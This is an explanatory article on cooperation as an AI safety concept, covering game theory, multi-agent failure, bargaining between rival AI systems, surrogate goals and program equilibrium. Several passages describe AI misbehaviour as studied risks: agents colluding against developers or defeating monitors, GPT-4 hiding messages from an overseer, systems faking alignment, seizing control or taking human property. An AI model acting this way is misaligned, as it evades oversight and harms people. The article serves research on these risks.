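# Cooperation between AI systems and between AI developers as a safety concept

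## What cooperation means here and why it is a safety question

In AI safety, cooperation means acting so that all parties end up better off than if each had pursued only its own interest. The parties can be AI systems that work for different people, or the companies and governments that build such systems. Most safety research is about alignment, which means whether a single AI system does what its owner wants. The claim here is that alignment is not enough, because AI systems that each obey their owners can still produce disaster together, and so can developers who each want safety.

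*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first half of the claim with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco. Three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings because that secures the most seats for their own users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match demand that does not exist. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot dine, even though nothing malfunctioned.

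*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems already trade assets and recommend actions to military commanders. It argues that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine is the cause.

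### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Room for cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the agenda that set out cooperative AI as a research field, arranges situations on a scale from full agreement to full conflict. At one end, interests coincide and the parties only need to coordinate, that is, to choose actions that fit together. Drivers, for example, do not much care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. At the other end, as in chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, and cooperation is impossible. Mixed-motive situations fall between the two, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict.

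Most of life falls between pure conflict and pure common interest, and so does most of game theory. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the results, the great majority contain some common interest. Yet machine learning became famous for playing chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has neglected the cases that matter more.

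Cooperation that benefits some parties by harming others is collusion, as when firms agree to keep prices high and their customers pay more. In AI safety, the party harmed may be the developer, as when several AI agents work together against its wishes. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" more broadly, for the process by which a whole society arrives at good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. Though appealing, this broader sense makes it harder to ask who gains and who loses from a particular act of cooperation.

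### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a mixed-motive situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised around 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry cites a count of more than a thousand articles on it from the 1960s and 1970s.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work for rival companies and share a data link. Each can cooperate by using only its fair share of the link, or defect by flooding it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

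| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Greater intelligence doesn't help, since both agents already understand the game perfectly, and neither does talking, since it doesn't change the payoffs.

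Repetition does help, because a defection today can cost the defector all later cooperation. Let each player value the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. A low δ can reflect impatience, or just a good chance that there will be no next round. Now let the partner play a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates with such a partner earns

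3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after it:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from betrayal, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from betraying a trusting partner and the payoff from facing a hostile one. If δ is the probability of another round, a 50% chance is enough.

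Under grim trigger, though, one garbled message that looks like a defection ends cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, lets a player make amends, but its milder punishment deters defection only over a longer horizon. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. The player gains 2 now but loses 3 next round, so cooperation holds only if δ is at least two thirds.

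If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even without a known last round, permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium at any δ. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* covers these strategies and the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, good and bad, so repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely. AI agents may not interact repeatedly at all. An agent that a user starts for one transaction and then deletes has no next round, unless a reputation attaches to its owner.

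### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues name four things that help parties reach the better outcome. They illustrate each with self-driving cars, and each addresses a different obstacle studied in game theory.

Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do based on their beliefs, aims and skills. A self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has seen the car. Two researchers who would both prefer to work together can end up on separate projects just because one misjudged what the other wanted.

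Communication matters when the parties understand their situation but several outcomes are still possible. In the stag hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and the worst result for either is to wait for the stag alone. Both may know this and still settle for hares. If one says "stag" and the other understands, the problem is solved, because the speaker has no reason to lie. Communication can fail when interests conflict. If two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, one can announce a plan to go straight, but the other can pretend not to hear.

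Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. Car B may be willing to let car A cut across its lane, but only if it believes A will keep moving. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B now gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A's commitment has to be conditional, because if A had bound itself to cooperate regardless, B would have defected and gotten 5.

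Institutions are the rules, norms and bodies that shape how the parties interact, such as driving on the left, courts and congestion charges. They can change the game itself. For example, a fine of 3 for every defection would turn the 5 in the table into 2 and the 1 into −2, so each agent would do better by cooperating whatever the other did.

### Three ways for groups of AI systems to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

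Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. In one demonstration, one model had learned American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another had learned Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, so the failure rate itself means little. The demonstration is useful because each model would have driven well alongside others trained on the same rules.

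Conflict here means any outcome in a mixed-motive situation where some party could have been better off without anyone being worse off. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all count. One example involving AI is a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran eight simulated nations. All five models showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions.

Collusion is cooperation that somebody has good reason not to want. German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent in markets with competition, and by 28 per cent in markets with exactly two stations. Nobody observed an agreement between the algorithms, so the evidence for collusion is the pattern of margins, which is what one would expect if the programs had learned that undercutting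 a rival is unprofitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing the interests that cause them.

### Disposition, capability and alignment

An agent may fail to cooperate because it is unable to or because it tends not to. *CooperBench*, a January 2026 test of coding agents, is a clear example of inability. Agents working together performed much worse than a single agent with the same total workload, though no agent had anything to gain from the failure. A cooperative disposition, by contrast, is what a system tends to do when cooperation is possible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, gives spite,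 vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples of tendencies worth measuring. Some tendencies can both help and harm. For example, willingness to punish sustains cooperation under grim trigger but also prolongs feuds.

Cooperativeness also differs from kindness. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma earns 0 against any partner who notices and defects, so few owners would deploy it. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore wants agents that are disposed to reach mutual benefit even when some of the other agents try to exploit them.

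Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between an AI system and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and cooperation as mainly a "horizontal" problem among several principals. If alignment succeeds, the system takes on its principal's interests, including any that conflict with other people's, so perfectly aligned agents acting for two rival companies would still be rivals.

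There is some experimental evidence that AI agents that behave well individually can behave worse in groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams met business goals better but followed the models' rules of conduct less closely. Agents given a narrow part of the work lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the general conclusion that alignment "does not compose". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its teams shared a business goal rather than bargaining as rivals, and some of the agents were themselves misaligned.

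In Critch's stories, automated companies compete until their activity no longer serves human beings. Sceptics of the larger claim reasonably reply that an AI chief executive that was really aligned with its board would surely tell the board where things were heading and help it negotiate a way out with the other companies. On this view, whoever solves alignment can leave the problem of cooperation to the aligned systems. The other side answers that competition prevents this, because a board that fears faster rivals tells its AI system to stop checking in. Every other board does the same, and all of them wish the others would stop. Each system is following its instructions. Both sides can call this a failure of bargaining, but they disagree about whether capable, aligned systems would repair it in time without anyone having prepared them to.

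### AI systems and their developers

The boards in that argument are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and AI developers may be in one too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, starts with companies that would prefer to build AI more safely than competition lets them. Testing costs money and delays release, so if the first company to market gains customers and scarce talent, a more cautious company loses out on both. The usual correctives are weak because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. The argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which the paper concedes may not exist, since latecomers in many industries have done better.

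They list five factors that make cooperation between companies more likely, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the table above. Cooperation is easier when the shared gain from it is high (the 3), when defecting alone brings little extra (the 5), when mutual defection hurts everyone (the 1), and when a company that cooperates alone does not lose much (the 0). The repetition condition gives a rough idea of how much these payoffs matter. The necessary δ is 0.5 with the payoffs in the table. It falls to 0.25 if the 3 is raised to 4, to about 0.33 if the 5 is cut to 4, and only to about 0.44 if the 1 is cut to 0.5.

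The 0, which does not appear in that condition, matters through the fifth factor, trust. Suppose δ is 0.6 and a company thinks its rival may be playing grim trigger but may also be a habitual defector. Over the whole game, opening with cooperation earns the company 1 point more than defecting from the start if the rival is trustworthy, and 1 point less if not. The company should therefore cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-two chance that the rival is trustworthy. At a δ of 0.75, the possible gain rises to 4 points, and a one-in-five chance is enough. Companies that expect to deal with each other for a long time therefore need much less trust to start cooperating.

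The two levels are connected because developers in a race train and deploy the AI systems that later encounter each other. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers test their systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. Testing them together would require rivals to coordinate, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. A company in a hurry is likely to drop such tests early. AI systems could also help developers cooperate by acting as mediators or monitoring whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

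### The argument over cooperative dispositions

One argument for giving AI systems a cooperative disposition as well as cooperative skills is that an agent can be excellent at reading others and making credible promises and still be spiteful. Dispositions also appear to respond to training. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which simple learning agents cooperated more once their designers gave them a dislike of inequality or more concern for future rewards (a higher δ). Removing a tendency such as spite may be easier than getting a system's goals exactly right, and might do some good even where alignment fails. For example, a training process that rewards agents for outscoring one another also rewards them for doing harm, and a developer can avoid such a process without knowing precisely what goals the agents will end up with. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize more generally that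 large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit society. They reason that gains in the ability to coerce largely cancel out when everybody has them, while gains in the ability to cooperate add up.

The case against cooperation is that nobody can be sure whom AI systems will cooperate with. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and they fail if the two collude. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) warns that superintelligent systems might rationally cooperate at the expense of human interests. The textbook chapter *Cooperation* suggests one reason: humans may take far longer than AI systems to return a favour, so an AI system that cooperates in order to get favours back may come to prefer working with other AI systems. Agents can also cooperate well for harmful purposes, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform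 Hugging Face. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative skills are hard to separate from harmful ones. An agent that understands what a partner needs also knows where it is weak, and the ability to make credible promises also makes threats credible. Communication skills can likewise help systems collude. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in 2024, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time without being trained to do so, and it succeeded more often when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

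## Would rival advanced AI systems fight or bargain?

Suppose two advanced AI systems, A and B, have different goals and compete for the same resources, such as data centres and their power supply. They could fight, by cyberattack or with human armies, or they could agree on a split. Fighting seems like a mistake for both, because it would destroy some of the resources. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would have produced.

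Wars between human states pose the same puzzle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) complained that most accounts explain why a government might find war attractive, but not why the two sides failed to reach a deal both would have preferred.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are rivals for a stake worth 100, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both sides therefore do better by agreeing to any split that gives A between 50 and 70, because B then gets between 30 and 50.

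This range is 20 wide, which equals the total cost of fighting. If the stake is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the stake finely enough.

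Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. War then seems worth 70 to A and 40 to B, so no split of 100 satisfies both. Their estimates differ by 0.3, or 30 points of the stake, which is more than the 20 that peace would save.

Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon concludes that each side must know something the other does not. For example, A might have found a flaw in B's software. A cannot reveal this, because B would then repair the flaw. B also has little reason to believe A's boasts, since a weak A would make the same ones.

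Private information can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war. B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. B will accept no less than 30 if its cost is 10, but will accept 10 if its cost is 30. A can therefore demand 70, which B accepts in either case, or 90, which B accepts only if its cost is high. Demanding 90 gets A 90 if B accepts and a war worth 50 to A if B refuses, so it is better for A on average whenever A thinks the high cost is more likely than not. A can't rely on B's word that its cost is 10, because B would say the same if its cost were 30.

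### Deals that neither side can trust

Even when both sides have full information, a deal can fail because one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the sides are dividing something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. Attacking first is an advantage, so A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will break any agreement that gives it less than 65, and B will break any agreement that gives A more than 55. No split is therefore stable, although both would prefer a peaceful 60–40 split to a war in which they attack at once. Repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because the loser may not exist in the next round.

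Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. Even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason that one side would attack regardless of what diplomacy achieved. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of bargains both sides would accept and makes the other causes of war more dangerous. AI systems that could disable one another within minutes might come closer to the extreme case.

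A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B must divide 100 every year for four years. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner keeps everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 from next year. By fighting now, B expects 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. If B waits, A can give it at most all 100 this year, and after that need only give it what it could expect from a war next year, 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20. B would get at most 120 by waiting, so it does better by attacking now. A would be willing to promise B 40 a year, since B would get 160 and A would get 240, more than the 150 and 230 they expect from war. But next year A will have no reason to keep the promise.

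In this example, B fears the peace it would have to accept, not a later attack by A. Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. That may be hard for AI systems whose strength consists of their own abilities, which can change within months.

Some stakes may be impossible to divide, such as control over a single successor system. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because the parties can usually compensate each other with other goods, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. In the original example, a lottery that A wins 60 per cent of the time is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that the loser of the draw has no reason to concede unless something binds it, because conceding leaves it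 with nothing, while war is still worth 50 to A or 30 to B.

### Would greater capability be enough?

Clifton wrote that analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, might have ways to reach agreement that states lack. System A could give system B a copy of itself to examine until B understood A's strength and intentions. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, copies of both systems could inspect each other and report only what the deal required. The two could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

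If AI systems can each disclose information and bind themselves on condition that the other does the same, a deal that avoids the waste of conflict is always available in theory. But early systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could build more transparent successors, a system that paused to do so might fall behind a rival that didn't. Some systems may also be so complex that others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running computationally intensive simulations of them.

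Disclosure also does not prevent incompatible commitments. In the original example, A might bind itself to accept nothing below 68, and B nothing below 45. Each demand leaves the other side better off than war would, but together they add up to 113. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment. Making the commitments revocable might not help, because a system that backs down whenever demands clash invites others to demand more.

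One objection is that any AI system clever enough to fight such a war will also be clever enough to avoid it. This has some force when the cause is private information, which better tools for disclosure could reduce. It has less force when the cause is incompatible commitments, because each side must act before it knows what the other has done. DiGiovanni accepts that advanced systems will probably adopt safer ways of bargaining without outside help, but an early system, or a person directing it, might first make a crude commitment that rules them out. DiGiovanni also reports that the models of the time were mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, though such findings can go out of date quickly.

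Technical work on conflict is worth doing only if ordinary alignment research would not achieve the same result. Clifton considers two ways alignment research might fall short. An aligned system could still start a war that its owners would have rejected on reflection, perhaps by making an irreversible commitment before anyone had thought it through. Alignment could also fail, in which case developers might still be able to make the system less inclined to fight.

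Clifton warns that strengthening credible commitments could raise the losses from conflict overall, because they can back threats as well as promises. Writing a manual for human overseers seems safer. It would explain which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in their AI systems and which to discourage.

### Dispositions that make a deal easier or harder

Spite narrows the bargaining range. In the first example, A and B know the odds. If B also values each point A loses as much as each point it gains, the most B will let A have falls from 70 to 60. B would rather fight than accept a 65–35 split, for example, because that split gives B 5 more than war would but gives A 15 more. If A is equally spiteful, A refuses anything below 60, so only the 60–40 split remains, and the slightest disagreement about the odds is enough for war.

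Clifton thinks AI systems are unlikely to be purely spiteful or to prefer punishing the other side forever over accepting a second-best deal. Milder versions of these preferences cause the same kind of harm to a lesser degree. Two vengeful systems that want different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make any.

Different ideas of fairness can cause the same trouble without any ill will. A might think it deserves 65 because it has more use for the resources, while B might think that shares should reflect strength, which would give A 60. If each refuses what it considers unfair, they fight over 5 points. Clifton lists among the possible remedies a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which B sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but not often enough for A to gain by making it. A gets 65 if B accepts and 50 if they fight,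 so B should accept a little less than two thirds of the time. A then expects slightly less than the 60 it would have got by offering the split B considers fair.

Another useful disposition is willingness to negotiate before striking. A leading AI system might be unsure whether it could seize control, but fear that a rival with different goals will soon catch up. Much writing about AI portrays the next system as a hostile competitor, and a model that learned from those stories might expect war and strike early. Developers could add training examples in which AI systems share power or combine their goals, and could train models to be more averse to risk. This would matter most when the outcome of an attack is uncertain, because a system that expects to lose already has reason to avoid war, and one that expects an easy victory has little reason to negotiate.

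The case for shaping these tendencies early is that early systems may bind or design later ones. Early training could also instil a dislike of conflict before a misaligned system can fake good behaviour. Clifton's likely sources of harmful tendencies include training that rewards systems for outscoring one another and human data, from which a system may copy biases that people would disown on reflection. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spite, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models and how to steer them. It is uncertain whether a tendency survives further training, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has asked for research on this question.

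### Surrogate goals

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful. One proposal, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), concerns threats. In its example, a business owner named Bob has an AI agent that negotiates for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

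Bob can prepare for this by choosing an act that would cost Alice the same but do him no harm, such as burning $100 of her own money. He then gives his agent a surrogate goal of preventing the fire, which it cares about exactly as much as preventing the advertisements, and he lets Alice verify this. Alice can now threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success as before. If the agent refuses, she burns it and Bob loses nothing. Bob can give Alice a reason to switch by making the agent care slightly more about preventing the fire than about preventing the advertisements.

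According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined someone who adopts a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres almost never occur naturally, so the aversion would not interfere with ordinary life, but the person might still hand over money to an extortionist who threatened to make one. A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats that are carried out, but does not reduce what victims lose by giving in.

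The main difficulty is making the new threat attractive enough to replace the original without making extortion more profitable. If it is not attractive enough, the threatener returns to the original threat or punishes the target for adopting the surrogate goal. The right balance can also change, for instance if new mining technology makes platinum cheap. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side may know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. The threatener may also doubt that the surrogate goal is real, since an agent that really cares about platinum spheres has good reason to hide it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start.

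Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. A three-step procedure came close. The model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less willing to give in if its context shows that the original threat is harmless. A variant added fine-tuning for the translation step.

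The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without any threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the fine-tuned models.

These results show that models can be trained to behave this way, at least in simple cases. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and could only give in or refuse. Some models at first gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. More importantly, the experiment had no independent threatener deciding what to threaten. It tested whether the target responded consistently, but not whether a rational opponent would change its threats as intended.

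### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so nobody has to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that claim an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. By default the countries use their armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war.

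| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries now tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, make any demand by sending only a political leader, and treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. These instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone would face invasion. The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs in the table stay the same.

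In one equilibrium of this game, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so both demand it one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. They would also help at any other rate of demands, provided the representatives play both versions of the game the same way. If the representatives treated a clash as harmless, they would have good reason to demand the desert more often, and the benefit could disappear.

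AI systems could do something similar by agreeing to simulate a war and abide by the result. In the original example, a simulation that A wins 60 per cent of the time would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from a real war. DiGiovanni also describes "renegotiation", in which each system keeps its original demand but proposes a less destructive outcome if the demands clash. A system that would have triggered a doomsday device might agree to a contest without one if the other system had adopted the same procedure.

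The main difficulty is getting each party to join. A system may fear that its rival will demand more once failure would do less harm, or that the two will disagree over which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. Under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had conceded to the other's demand. In the earlier clash, where A demanded 68 and B demanded 45, A would get at least 55 and B at least 32, compared with 50 and 30 from war.

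The guarantee depends partly on what each agent believes about rivals that refuse to take part. It also requires agents to verify how a rival would have acted in other circumstances, which is more demanding than reading its promises. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one published procedure needs fixing because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves agents open to exploitation.

### Where this leaves people

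Peace between A and B need not be good for humans. A safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties to the bargain, and humanity is not a party unless one of the systems represents it. If the 100 points include land, energy and money that people now own, the AI systems could avoid a war by splitting them 60–40 and leave people with nothing.

The methods that make agreement easier also favour AI systems over people. Two AI systems may be able to exchange copies or read each other's code, but a human government has no comparable way to show its intentions. An AI system that no longer needed human workers might gain more by taking people's property than by trading with them. A general willingness to bargain would then be of little use. The system would have to want a fair bargain with humans in particular, and making it want that is an alignment problem. Close coordination between AI systems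 would also make misaligned ones harder to contain, because people might face millions of copies acting together instead of one faulty system at a time.

Supporters of cooperative training can answer that a war between AI systems could kill everyone, and that humans would have no say in that either. They could train AI systems to cooperate except where cooperation would defeat oversight, such as when one system checks another for deception. That is presumably harder than training them to be more cooperative in general.

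DiGiovanni gives an example in which the two concerns conflict. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even one that would prevent further harm. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when contact with humans is impossible, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because the system itself would have to judge whether humans were out of reach and whether its new goal was really a surrogate.

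## Programs that read each other's code before acting

When two parties play a prisoner's dilemma once, neither has reason to believe the other's promise to cooperate. This changes if each side leaves the decision to a computer program and the programs can read each other's code before acting. Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that two such programs can cooperate even if they never meet again.

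A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither side could do better by submitting a different one. Open-source game theory, named after software whose code anyone may inspect, studies such programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also applies it to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

### Cooperating only with a copy

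Tennenholtz's program compares the other side's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Suppose A and B both submit it, with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a side that defects against a cooperator, who gets 0. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 3.

If B submits anything else, the codes differ and A's program defects. B then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. To get 5, B's program would have to defect while A's cooperates, but B can't change what its program does without changing the code. The same holds for A, so neither gains by switching.

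The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee. The idea is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy behaves. Two rival companies would have to agree on the exact text in advance. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written.

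### Cooperation by proof

One repair uses mathematical proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that cooperate with partners whose code differs from theirs but never cooperate with a defector. Critch and colleagues study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every possible text up to a set length and cooperates only if it finds a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

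When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, the two cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. Both copies still find a proof because of a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

By Löb's theorem, if you can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", you can prove the statement itself. This applies to the statement "both copies cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the code, so the theorem guarantees that the proof of cooperation exists.

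Ignoring limits on proof length, the argument for the theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, both copies cooperate". Suppose L is provable. Then one can also prove that L is provable, and the two proofs together yield a proof that both copies cooperate, which makes them cooperate. So if L is provable, both copies cooperate. This is L itself, so the reasoning proves L, and the copies cooperate. Critch's 2016 paper proves a version of the theorem for programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

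In practice the search would take far too long to run. Researchers work out what such programs would do by proving theorems about them.

### Trusting programs that defect

Critch and colleagues show that intuitions about these programs can be badly wrong. They pair DUPOC with a more trusting program, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If CUPOD can only consider proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because any proof that the program will defect is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

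Two copies of CUPOD with a high limit on proof length defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. A proof that both copies defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the copies find it. By the same theorem, the suspicious program, which defects by default, cooperates with its copy.

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and vice versa. The same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length, so when the two programs meet, one must cooperate and the other must defect. Since no program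 can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must be the one that defects. With the payoffs above, it gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected one of the 2022 examples, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". The program defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. If it found a proof of that statement, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, so the statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem then shows that it is provable, so the program defects. Duclaux and colleagues verified their results with the proof checker Lean.

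### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate the other program and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program acts against it and does the same.

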